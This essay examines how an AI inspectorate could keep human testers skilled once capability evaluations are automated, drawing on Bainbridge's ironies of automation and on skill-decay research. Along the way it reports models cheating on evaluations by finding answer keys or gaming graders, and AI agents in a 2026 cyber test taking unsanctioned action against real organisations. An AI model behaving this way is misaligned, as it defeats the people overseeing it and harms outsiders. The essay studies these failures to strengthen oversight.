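# Keeping Human Inspectors Able to Test AI Models After Routine Evaluation Is Automated

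## What inspectors of AI models would do, and what AI agents can do for them

An AI inspectorate would be a body of technical staff that checks compliance with an international agreement on AI on behalf of its parties. No such body exists. Nuclear and chemical weapons treaties have had inspectors for decades, and writers on AI borrow freely from them. For example, in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) reviews 24 tools that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses on nuclear programmes and asks which would also work for AI.

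Part of an AI inspectorate's work would be capability evaluation, which means testing what an AI model can do, such as whether it can find flaws in software or break into a computer network unaided. Government institutes already run such tests and automate much of the work. Software launches the attempts, and a second AI model may grade them and read the records afterwards. Inspectors would still have to step in when the automated process gave a wrong or suspicious answer, but by then they might not have tested a model by hand for years. An inspectorate would therefore need a way to maintain skills that its inspectors no longer routinely use.

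The closest thing to an international body is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was founded under another name in November 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network shares methods but does not carry out inspections. Its guide for outside evaluators, NAAIMES (2026), goes through the steps of an evaluation in order. National institutes such as AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), do the testing.

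### What the proposals ask of inspectors

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to hold AI development back. Its main limits apply to computation, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Inspectors would at first have standing physical access to AI chips. Any cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not yet exist.

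Those inspectors would work mainly with hardware, as would inspectors under most plans of this kind, which, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), rely largely on controlling the machines that build frontier AI. But computation is only a proxy for danger. Scher and colleagues point out that algorithms and data keep improving, so a model at the permitted limit when the treaty takes effect may be far more capable than a model of that size today. Counting chips cannot reveal this, so somebody has to test the models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which works from the same draft treaty, defines inspectors as employees of the verification authority who carry out specific monitoring or inspection tasks, a definition broad enough to include testing.

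Two other proposals involve testing models directly. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suppose that states will want to evaluate each other's models, for instance to check that capabilities are advancing slowly. Such an evaluation must test the model that the other side actually uses, avoid leaking either side's secrets, and be a good test. Hardware could help with the first two requirements. A "trusted execution environment", a protected area of a chip, would run only code that both sides had approved. Scher and Thiergart have no comparable fix for the quality of the test, because the science of evaluation is young. They also raise the possibility that a mutually trusted AI system could conduct the evaluations itself.

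In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give an example rule that is closer to what an inspectorate might enforce. Frontier models would have to be tested for how much they widen access to weapons of mass destruction, and large-scale deployment would wait until any unmanageable risk had been dealt with. They see much of the verification problem as establishing which models, data and code a state used, so that the desired tests can be run on them. They propose six layers of assurance for this: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors for things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. None of the six is a corps of testers, and they leave the question of which tests would catch the danger to other work.

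An inspectorate's staff might run the tests themselves, watch a developer or another state run them, or review the results afterwards. Each of these takes many hours of work by people who can tell a sound test from a bad one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes physical inspection as the verification tool with the strongest precedent, but also as labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. An inspectorate short of staff would have good reason to automate what it could.

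### One evaluation, from the worry to the report

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports on a model that the American company Anthropic had just announced. AISI had tracked the danger of AI-enabled attacks on computer networks since 2023, first by questioning models in a chat window and then with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. However, each exercise tests a skill in isolation, while a real intrusion chains dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore still needed to test whether a model could carry an attack through a company's network from beginning to end.

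AISI built a practice network, or cyber range, called "The Last Ones". The attack on it has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take people 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attacker must extract sensitive data from a protected internal database, which requires scouting the network, stealing credentials, moving from machine to machine and reverse-engineering software. The 32 steps are grouped into nine milestones. Someone had to define each step and decide what would count as passing it.

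A language model on its own only produces text, so inspectors next need to build a harness, the software that gives the model tools and memory and records what it does. For "The Last Ones" this was a standard loop in which the model reasons in writing, issues a command, reads the result and reasons again. The commands went to virtual machines running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools. Inspectors also have more routine engineering to do. AISI has complained that every new cyber evaluation meant setting up sealed-off computers, connecting agents to models and writing run scripts again, and it published a toolkit, Inspect Cyber, to avoid this repetition.

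The next task is elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. A tester who does this badly will report that a model can't do something when it only lacked the time or the tools. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words in which models read and write), and performance was still improving at that limit, so the published result is a lower bound on the model's ability. Small faults in a test can also hide ability. *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, by the AI research group Transluce, describes how the group's software detected that a cyber test called InterCode lacked some packages that the model kept trying to use. Adding the packages, without changing the model, raised the success rate of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, from 68.6% to 78%.

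Someone must also weigh the risks of elicitation. In a later cyber evaluation, AISI gave the models open internet access and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous behaviour, because a capable human attacker would not face those limits. On 28 July 2026, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, an anonymity network. AISI later disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

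Mythos Preview made ten attempts at "The Last Ones", a chain of 32 steps. The scorer, which is the program, person or AI model that decides whether an attempt succeeded, tracked how far each attempt got. Three attempts reached the end, which no model had done before. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Those numbers can overstate or understate a model's ability, which is why evaluators read transcripts, the full records of what a model wrote and did. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), a score is too high when the model finds the answer key or exploits the scoring code, and too low when a tool is missing, a prompt contradicts itself or the model needlessly refuses. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The volume of transcripts makes them hard to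 review. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 of them, many with the equivalent of dozens of pages. At thirty pages each, the total would be about 190,000 pages.

Careless interpretation could cause the worst mistakes about the Mythos Preview result. The model failed on a further range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at such attacks, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range before reaching the industrial part. This caution proved wise, as AISI later reported that a newer version of the same model completed "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts and "The Last Ones" in six. The model's successes needed equally careful interpretation. The ranges had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded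 only that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has a way in, and could not be certain about well-defended ones.

### How much of this AI already does

Machines have taken over running the attempts most completely, with scoring close behind. The Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) defines automated evaluation as testing by repeatable methods that score each item without direct human judgement, and adds that a language model often does the scoring. Ududec said in *Beyond Pass/Fail*, a talk about AISI's methods, that automated tests of AI agents had become standard in both industry and government by July 2025. An AISI tool called optstop now also helps decide when to stop a test, continuing where the estimate is still uncertain and stopping where more attempts would add little.

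AI models also read transcripts for the institutes. CAISI built a tool that uses a language model to search its past evaluation records for cheating, and found cases where models had obtained solutions and cases where they had gamed the grader. People checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported. AISI and a partner, Meridian Labs, built a similar tool, Inspect Scout, which uses an AI model to answer an evaluator's questions about transcripts. An example question in AISI's instructions is whether a misconfigured environment kept the agent from completing its task, which the model answers with yes or no. The evaluator can check the answers against examples that people have labelled, as Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* explains. This check requires people who can label transcripts correctly.

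AI agents are also starting to maintain the tests. Inspect Evals, a widely used public collection of more than 200 evaluations, includes workflows for coding agents to review every evaluation for a given fault, prepare new evaluations for submission, and check contributions against the standards that an agent can check. These workflows show that the maintainers want agents to do these jobs, but not how many of the jobs agents do.

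Research prototypes automate more of this work than the institutes are known to. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) presents EvalAgent, which uses coding agents to write whole evaluations, including the metrics. Between 62.5% and 65% of the evaluations ran as written, so people had to debug about a third by hand, and the paper describes agent evaluation in general as still largely manual. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (Ren and Ahn, 2026) describes a process that uses AI evaluators to grade a business-analysis agent and then audits its own evidence and rules. One audit showed that the evaluators had seen only about 6% of the text of the agent's long reports. When they saw all of it, the share of twenty reports that passed as free of contradictions fell from 90% to 5%. Neither prototype tests for dangerous abilities, where a wrong answer does more harm and the model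 may have been trying to cheat.

Bousetouane (2026) gives the clearest plan for the human experts' role, which he calls "Human-on-the-Bridge", in *ProofAgent Harness*, a preprint from a company that builds such a system. Before the test starts, the expert defines its goals, sets the scoring rules, describes the characters that the AI jurors will play, and adds new traps if the library has none for the risk being tested. The software then runs the trials, scores them, settles disagreements among the jurors and writes the report. Bousetouane argues that reviewing every transcript is slow, expensive and inconsistent, and he is surely right about the cost. *From Scores to Process Evidence*, a keynote at ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives experts a larger role. They also begin by defining the claim, the milestones and the criteria for success, but they return at the end to review evidence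 that the AI scanners have prepared.

Moving people to the set-up stage assumes that they will still know how to set up a test. Experts learn much of this by watching tests go wrong, which they can't do if they leave before the first attempt. Bringing them back at the end may not be enough. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 auditors were given a set of AI helpers for finding failures in shopping assistants. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. The auditors were meant to make the final judgement, but they frequently accepted the AI's assessments and draft reports with little change.

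### The two abilities at issue

An inspectorate that automated its routine tests would still need people who could design new ones, because tests become too easy as models improve. AISI expects that ranges without defenders will soon be so easy that they can't distinguish the strongest models from one another, and it plans harder ones with active monitoring and incident response. An agent can rerun the old range and maintain its code, but someone has to notice that a perfect score on it no longer means much, work out what a dangerous model could do that a merely good one couldn't, and turn that into the steps and milestones of a new test.

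The inspectorate would also need people who could recheck a result without relying on the system that produced it. Suppose an automated evaluation finds that a state's new model cannot get past the twelfth step of a network attack, and a rival state disputes the finding. The AI reader has found no problems in the transcripts. An inspector would have to read them, judge whether the model failed because it lacked the skill or only because a software package was missing, fix the test harness if necessary, and run the attack again.

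## Bainbridge's argument that automation makes human skill more important

After years of leaving evaluation to software, an inspector may have to read raw transcripts, repair a harness and rerun an attack. Industrial operators faced the same problem long before AI models existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes it in process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied how people control industrial processes, used "irony" to mean a set of circumstances that leads to the opposite of what one would expect. Designers may automate a plant because they think its operators are unreliable, but they still leave the operators whatever tasks nobody could work out how to automate.

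The paper came out four years after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in the United States. Strauch (2017), in a paper also titled *Ironies of Automation*, recalls that investigators blamed operator error and that managers, designers and regulators then called for removing operators from such systems altogether. Bainbridge was among those who explained why this would make things worse. She does not number the steps of her argument, but they run roughly as follows:

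1. Automation leaves people with two jobs: monitoring the automatic system, and taking over (or calling someone more experienced) when it goes wrong.
2. Both jobs need skill and knowledge that people keep only by using them.
3. Automation removes most of the occasions for using them.
4. The cases that still reach people are harder than average, because by then something has usually gone wrong.
5. So the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, "may need the greatest investment in human operator training".

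### What operators lose when they stop operating

The loss of manual skill is the easiest to see. Bainbridge cites studies in which operators moved a process from one steady level to another. Experienced operators made few adjustments and the output changed smoothly, while beginners made it swing around the target. Operators lose the fine points of this skill, such as how far to turn a control and when, if they don't use them, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching an automated process may now perform like a beginner. If the output swings, he will also struggle to tell whether the plant is faulty or his own correction was wrong.

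Strauch, who investigated transport accidents for the American government, found this pattern aboard the cruise ship Crown Princess. The captain and a senior colleague had entered the wrong sea state into the automatic navigation system and then left the bridge. The second mate saw the ship making turns he could not explain, so he switched the system off and steered by hand. His corrections made the turns worse. The ship heeled 24 degrees, injuring 298 of the 4,454 people aboard.

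Testing an AI model takes almost no manual skill of this kind, since little depends on the timing of a keystroke. But an inspector who rebuilds a test harness after years away may face a confusion much like the second mate's, unable to tell whether poor results come from a weak model or from his own bad set-up.

Knowledge also fades when people don't use it, and they recall more quickly what they use often. Bainbridge gives the example of a school subject that the reader passed an exam in and has not thought about since. She adds that operators develop their knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it worked, and that people taught in a classroom without practical exercises will probably understand and remember little. The same would apply to an inspector who knew the usual faults of a test only from a manual.

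The people who monitored the first automated plants had once run those plants by hand. Bainbridge reports a concern, now her most quoted, that automated systems were "riding on their skills, which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have". A plant could therefore run safely for years on knowledge that nobody was replacing, and its good record would be weak evidence of how the next generation would cope. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) applies the remark to penetration testers, who break into computer systems with permission to find weaknesses. It warns of newcomers who can operate powerful agents but lack the knowledge to debug them. Evaluators now at government institutes built many of their tests themselves, but an inspectorate founded some years from now would hire partly from people who never had to build their own.

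Bainbridge's remaining point is about the operator's awareness of the current state of the process, which she calls working storage. An operator in control keeps in mind predictions and decisions about what the plant is doing and what he will do next. This awareness takes time to develop, so manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must suddenly take over has to act on very little information.

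Inspectors have much more time than plant operators to work out what happened. A chemical reaction continues while the operator catches up, but a finished transcript doesn't change, so an inspector can take a day to reconstruct one attempt. Inspectors are limited instead by the number of transcripts they have to review.

### Checking a machine that does the job better

Bainbridge thought monitoring was in some ways harder than taking over. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can replace the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

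The half-hour limit matters less for inspectors, who would not have to watch a screen all night, but the problem with the log remains. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) notes that a person can keep prompting an AI agent, reviewing its work and approving its actions while paying only superficial attention to the details that need judgement. An inspector could likewise sign an automated report without examining it carefully, just as an operator can fill in a log without taking in the figures.

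Bainbridge then argues that the operator monitoring the computer has "an impossible task". A computer can make fully specified decisions faster than a person and take more factors into account, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge in more general terms whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the plant uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough, it is unclear what standard the operator should apply.

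An inspector with days to spare can at least repeat individual steps, but whether this is enough depends on what needs checking. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), which is about university mathematics, points out that overseeing AI takes less effort than doing the work only where there is an easy way to check the result. Where there isn't, as in judging whether a proof is valid, the checker needs full competence.

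Model tests contain both sorts of check. A clerk can compare a retrieved flag with the right answer. If the model fails, there is nothing to compare, and the inspector has to judge whether better elicitation would have got it further, which requires knowing how the attack works. This is awkward for an inspectorate, because "the model can't do it" is the finding on which other states would rely when they allowed the model to be used. (Whether a weaker checker can ever check a stronger system is a separate problem, which belongs with independent rechecks.)

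### Hard cases, and the time to solve them

Bainbridge argues that an operator who takes over from automation needs to be more skilled than average and have a lighter workload, because the process has probably gone wrong and will need unusual actions. But automation does not always leave people with the harder cases. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a result by the economists Autor and Thompson that automation raises the expertise a job demands when it removes the tasks that needed the least expertise, but not when it removes those that needed the most.

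Bainbridge's premise that automation leaves the harder tasks to people is plausible for an inspectorate set up soon, but it may not always hold. In model testing, the tasks automated most so far are mostly routine. Disputed findings would also tend to be hard, because easy ones would be settled quickly. However, some cases passed to inspectors would still be trivial, such as a full disk. And if agents became better than people at elicitation, the remaining work might need diplomacy more than technical skill.

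Time makes a larger difference, because pilots may have seconds to act and inspectors usually have days. Friedrichsen's *AI and the ironies of automation*, a series of blog posts that applies Bainbridge to AI agents, asks whether the comparison is valid. Bainbridge sorts processes by what happens if one simply stops them, which gives a way to work out how much the difference in time matters.

Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. An aircraft in flight has to be stabilised instead. If a process can be left alone for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. If it can fail within seconds, as a pressurised-water reactor can, it needs a reliable automatic response. If nobody can build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says the process should not be built. For slightly slower failures,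 operators may be able to "buy time" with responses they have practised until they can carry them out without thinking.

A doubtful test result is at the easier end of this range, because the inspectorate can suspend the finding, keep the transcripts and run the test again. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model of an organisation whose automated checker sometimes fails. An organisation that can safely delay a decision, suspend the affected service or bring in outside experts in time may need only a small reserve of human skill, or none.

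But a model can stay in use while inspectors suspend a finding about it. If an agreement makes deployment wait for a test, delay is safe, though the developer loses money. If the model is already in use and inspectors are testing it because they suspect a violation, every week of delay leaves the possible danger in place. The harm from pausing a test therefore depends on the agreement's rules. A test itself can also require an urgent response, as AISI found when its agents acted against outsiders in July 2026. That situation is closer to Bainbridge's reactor, and it calls for automatic containment.

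Having time also helps only if somebody suspects that something is wrong. In 2010 an oil pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, and alarms went off almost immediately in the control centre in Edmonton, Canada. Strauch describes how the operators misread them for more than 17 hours. They thought the cause was column separation, a break in the flow of oil inside the pipe, which operators treat by raising the pressure. They ran the pumps twice, for nearly an hour and a half in total, which pushed more oil out through the hole. They called in supervisors, who agreed with the wrong diagnosis. More than 800,000 gallons escaped, and the cleanup cost over $1 billion.

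Bainbridge ends her paper by observing that people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. The pipeline operators had most of a day and could have left the pumps off, but they lacked the knowledge that would have made them doubt their own explanation. Automation can make such doubt even less likely. Bainbridge notes that an automatic controller can "camouflage" a fault by compensating for it until the situation is out of control. An agent that runs evaluations might similarly work around a broken tool and return a believable score.

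Bainbridge's points about fine manual control, immediate awareness of the current state, and continuous monitoring depend on speed, so they mostly do not apply to inspection. Her point that people lose knowledge they don't use still applies, and inspectors still need that knowledge when a result looks odd, or when it looks normal but is wrong.

### Why a better checker can leave weaker people

Bainbridge's conclusion, that the most reliable systems may need the most training, is the step that Gan and Gan's model tests most directly. Their organisation has to catch a certain kind of error, using its staff and an automated checker. It chooses how much practice and training to pay for, and it bears the full cost of every error that it misses. The evidence from its different sources adds up:

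d′² = 0.25 + K + G

Here d′ measures how well the whole arrangement separates faulty work from sound work. The 0.25 is what people contribute without special training, K is the staff's trained ability, and G is the checker's contribution, which drops to zero when the checker fails. If the organisation accepts false alarms on 5% of sound work, it catches a share Φ(d′ − 1.645) of errors, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

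An organisation with a weak checker (G = 2.25) finds it worthwhile to maintain an ability of 5.12. It catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when the checker first fails. An organisation with a strong checker (G = 16) stops routine practice and lets ability fall to 0.48. It catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works but only 21.5% when it first fails, not far above the 12.6% that untrained people would catch. Retraining starts at once, and after ten periods the gap between the two organisations has shrunk to about six percentage points.

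In this model, a manager who minimises expected costs invests less in human skill when the checker already catches nearly everything, because an extra unit of skill then prevents fewer errors. Over a long history, the organisation with the strong checker misses 8.8% of errors on average, compared with 15.0% for the other organisation. Bainbridge wrote of designers who may have given little thought to the people left behind, but Gan and Gan show that human skill can also be neglected when managers weigh the decision carefully.

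These results are simulated, and the parameters are assumptions. The central mechanism also depends on human skill and the checker being substitutes for each other. A tool that made expert interpretation more valuable could have the opposite effect. The model also leaves out the time it takes somebody to recognise that the checker has failed, which could be long, judging by the pipeline operators' 17 hours.

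Two of its implications apply well to an inspectorate. First, an organisation can make up for missing skill by accepting more false alarms. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% lifts detection at the moment of failure from 21.5% to 50.6% with the strong checker. For an inspectorate, a false alarm would often mean only an unnecessary rerun, though a false public accusation would be more serious. Second, an organisation needs spare skill in advance and cannot rely on a promise to retrain people. If staff lose a tenth of their ability each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, an inspectorate that needs an ability of 1 throughout must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37. A few days' delay will not make up for a shortfall if the training takes months.

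### Bainbridge's remedies and their limits

She first suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. She expected some readers to find this laughable, and recommends simulator practice as the alternative. A primitive simulator is enough to teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Learning to diagnose faults can also require a simulator that changes over time, because some faults show only in how the readings move.

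Simulators can't reproduce unknown faults. Bainbridge therefore wants training to teach general strategies instead of fixed responses, for instance by presenting rare events that the trainer knows about and the trainee does not. Written procedures can't cover every possibility either, and she finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

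An inspectorate could adopt Bainbridge's first suggestion far more easily than a refinery could, because an inspector can run an old evaluation by hand without putting production at risk. Realistic simulation is also easy to provide, since a practice network for testing models is itself a simulation and software is easy to copy. Neither kind of practice prepares inspectors for unknown faults, however, and someone who reruns last year's test every month will become good only at finding last year's faults.

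Bainbridge also warns against making the computer fail more often just to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Her objection could also apply to seeded faults, which are errors planted in test results to see whether a checker finds them. It is weaker if the inspectorate tells its staff that it plants such errors and removes them before anyone relies on the results. She also distrusts displays that present information so well that operators need not think about it, because people remember better what they have had to work out. A neat AI summary of a long transcript may have the same drawback.

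### How later writers have judged the argument

Strauch counted 1,800 scholarly works that had cited Bainbridge's paper by November 2016. *Automation, artificial intelligence and robotics* introduces the special issue that the journal *Ergonomics* published for the paper's fortieth anniversary. *The ironies of automation… still going strong at 30?* (2012) concludes that greater dependence on technology requires more highly skilled and better-practised people. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) finds Bainbridge's warnings still relevant and adds five ironies, including the difficulty of understanding AI systems and of seeing their limits.

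Strauch concludes that the ironies remain unresolved and will probably stay so. No developer can promise a system without faults, so regulators and the public will keep demanding that a person be available. But he also reports that accidents have become rarer in aviation, refineries and nuclear power. In 1983 the United States commonly had two or three major airline accidents a year, and when he wrote, its most recent fatal commercial jet accident had been in 2013. He credits better equipment, procedures, oversight and training. This record seriously qualifies Bainbridge's argument, which gives an inspectorate reason to maintain its inspectors' skills but not to go back to running every test by hand.

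Strauch attributes much of the failure to adopt Bainbridge's remedies to money, since training is an expense that brings in no revenue. The airline involved in that 2013 accident had discouraged its pilots from flying manually even occasionally. He adds his own irony, that automation can hide incompetence as well as cause it. The captain of a small airliner that crashed near Columbus, Ohio, in 1994 had twice failed a qualifying flight examination on the first attempt, and he usually let the autopilot fly his instrument approaches. An inspector who never learned to test a model could likewise go unnoticed as long as the software produced good reports.

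In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) criticise the whole field that studies how people and machines work together. They argue that since the 1950s it has treated people as unreliable machine parts, and has used training either to limit them to what the system requires or to extend their abilities to fit it. They think variation in how people work is an asset, because designers can never foresee all the conditions their systems will meet. In one of their examples, anaesthetic teams had to invent an elaborate set-up routine to follow before each procedure to make a new monitoring system usable.

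Hollnagel and Dekker also identify an assumption that Bainbridge did not address explicitly, the "substitution principle", which holds that a machine can replace a person without changing anything else. That assumption would mislead an inspectorate, because when an agent takes over launching attempts, inspectors lose what they learned from watching those attempts fail. Their praise of variation is harder to apply, because states party to an agreement will want two inspectors to reach the same result. An inspectorate could let its staff choose how to search for a model's abilities and still hold them to fixed rules on what counts as a finding.

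Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to AI agents and summarize it as "oversight degrades the overseer". Users approve so many requests from an agent that they stop reading them, and they lose the expertise they would need to object. The paper adds that if developers train a model on those approvals, it may learn to produce whatever a tired person will accept, a danger that Bainbridge's plants did not have.

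Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. This reply is weaker for inspectors, who would mostly be evaluating a finished record. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Their reply, which applies directly to inspectors, is that reading an explanation critically takes the same abilities that heavy use of AI wears down, and that explanations can increase trust where it isn't deserved.

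Their remedies include having people regularly do the underlying task without AI, which is a version of Bainbridge's spell of hands-on control. Rules that merely require a human reviewer are much more common. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a survey by Green (2022) of 41 government policies that require people to oversee algorithms. Green concluded that people largely cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies can lend legitimacy to flawed systems. The same criticism would apply to an AI agreement that required an inspector to approve every automated finding but never tested whether the inspector could spot a wrong one.

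## Skill that fades, skill never learned and skill that goes out of date

An inspector who misses a wrong test result may have forgotten how to check it, may never have learned, or may only know how to check the models of three years ago. A manager who sees only the miss could easily choose the wrong remedy. Bainbridge described the first two problems in industrial plants, where operators get rusty and a later generation has never run the plant by hand. She had less reason to worry about knowledge going out of date, because a refinery changes slowly, whereas AI models can change a great deal within months.

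### The three losses and their cures

Skill decay is the loss of a skill through disuse. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) gives the example of military reservists, who may train only once or twice a year but must perform when the army calls them up. In an inspectorate, skill decay could affect a veteran who has not built a test for two years. She used to set up a harness in a morning, and she could tell from a transcript when a model was stuck on a missing software package. Now she needs practice, because she has to look up the commands and forgets checks she once made out of habit.

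Some skills are never learned because newcomers don't do the work that taught earlier staff. A recruit who joined after software took over the routine tests, and who has read only machine-generated reports, can explain every heading in a report. But he has never watched a test fail for a trivial reason and had to find out why. A refresher course won't help him, because it assumes he once had the skill. He needs an apprenticeship in which he builds tests and reads raw transcripts beside someone who can point out what he missed.

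*AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for doctors in training, calling the two problems "deskilling" and "never-skilling". It mentions a second-year resident who had a flawless AI-written note but struggled to explain the reasoning behind it. It also describes "mis-skilling", in which a learner picks up a flawed skill that looks like a sound one. If an AI reader regularly overlooked one kind of cheating, a recruit who learned from its reports might learn to overlook it too, and would then be harder to help than a recruit who knew he lacked the skill.

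An outdated skill is intact but no longer fits the systems to be tested. Suppose an expert who spent years testing chat models by questioning them must now test swarms of agents, in which many copies of a model divide up a task and message each other. She can question a model as well as ever, but no single conversation will show her what the swarm can do, and the evidence of a successful attack may be spread over hundreds of transcripts. More practice at questioning would make her better at a test that matters less each year, so she needs retraining on the new systems.

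The change from chat models to agents took about three years. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, security specialists in 2023 mainly used language models interactively, and connecting a model to other tools was tedious. Connecting them became easier during 2024, and by 2025 some prototype agents could match junior penetration testers. Around November 2025, developers released a stronger generation of models, and the success rate of one existing tool, cochise, rose by a factor of 16 to 25. A tester who knew that tool well was now wrong about which attacks were too hard for a model, even though she had forgotten nothing.

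One person can have more than one of these problems. A veteran who returns after two years is rusty, and the models have also changed while she was away. If her managers let her rerun only her old tests, she will recover her old skill but still be unprepared to test the new models.

### Other problems that look like lost skill

Automation bias is the tendency, at any level of skill, to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. An excellent tester can approve a wrong verdict because the software has been right the last two hundred times. Practice at building tests may do little to prevent this. Having her write down her own verdict on a transcript before she sees the software's might help more.

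An inspectorate can also lose skill because people leave, even if no individual's skill fades. Some will resign, and others may reach limits on how long staff can serve. The solution is to recruit early enough that newcomers overlap with the people they replace. If five veterans leave, the average score on an internal exam will fall even though everyone who stayed is as good as before, so the inspectorate has to compare each person with their own earlier results.

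Lost ability is hard to distinguish from reduced effort, because people who work with an AI tool may think less while they use it and still be able to do the work alone. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, review the early evidence and conclude that it does not establish a decline that persists once the help is gone. In one study they describe, 54 adults wrote essays in three 20-minute sessions over four months. Those who used a language model were worse at recalling quotations straight afterwards, and recordings of their brain activity showed weaker connectivity during the task. Both results would be expected of people who did less of the writing, and neither measures how well they could still write without the model.

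### How to tell the losses apart

The most useful single measurement is how well a person performs without AI help when they know they are being assessed. They can't accept an AI's verdict too readily, and they have little reason not to try, so the result is a fair estimate of their ability. People's ratings of their own skill can't replace this test. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 157 first-year medical students examining simulated patients, in which 95% to 98% overestimated their own performance.

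An assessor can't tell from a poor score alone whether a skill has faded, was never learned or has gone out of date. To find out, the assessor should set one familiar kind of test and one on a current system, compare the results with the person's earlier record, and repeat the familiar test after a few days of practice. The repeat helps because people relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) describes how some of the first researchers on skill retention experimented on themselves. One practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained over 11 days. Another returned to the typewriter after 25 years and again after 50, when he was over 80. They had lost some of their speed, but regained it in less time than they had taken to learn.

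The pattern of results would point to the cause roughly as follows:

| Problem | Familiar test, unaided | Current test, unaided | After a few days of familiar practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill decay | Below the person's own earlier score | Probably poor | Recovers quickly |
| Skill never acquired | Poor, with no earlier score to fall from | Poor | Improves slowly |
| Outdated skill | As good as before | Poor | Current test still poor |
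| Automation bias or reduced effort | As good as before | Good | Little change |

Automation bias and reduced effort both disappear under assessment, so an assessment can't be used to distinguish them. The inspectorate can tell them apart in ordinary work by planting errors in some results that carry an AI verdict and in others that don't. An inspector with automation bias will miss the errors mainly where the software has approved the result, whereas one who has stopped trying will miss them in both kinds of result.

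This method needs a record of what people could do before software took over the routine work. An inspectorate that starts measuring five years later cannot tell a veteran who has declined from one who was never very good. The assessor must also say whether speed or accuracy counts. Tatel found cases in which people came back faster but less accurate, or slower but more accurate, and in such cases the assessor cannot know whether they lost skill or changed their priorities. For example, an inspector who takes twice as long over a transcript after two years away may only be more careful.

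### What studies of disuse have found

Retention studies train people, leave them without practice for a while and test them again, so they measure only skill decay. They don't cover recruits who never learned the skill, which is why trials of people learning with AI help matter separately. They also rarely cover skill that goes out of date, because the task usually stays the same.

Arthur and colleagues combined 178 results from such studies. They expressed each loss as an effect size, d, which is the average score after disuse minus the average score straight after training, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores between people). At a d of −1, the average person after disuse performs worse than about 84% of people who have just finished training. The 84% describes that person's rank and does not measure how much skill has been lost.

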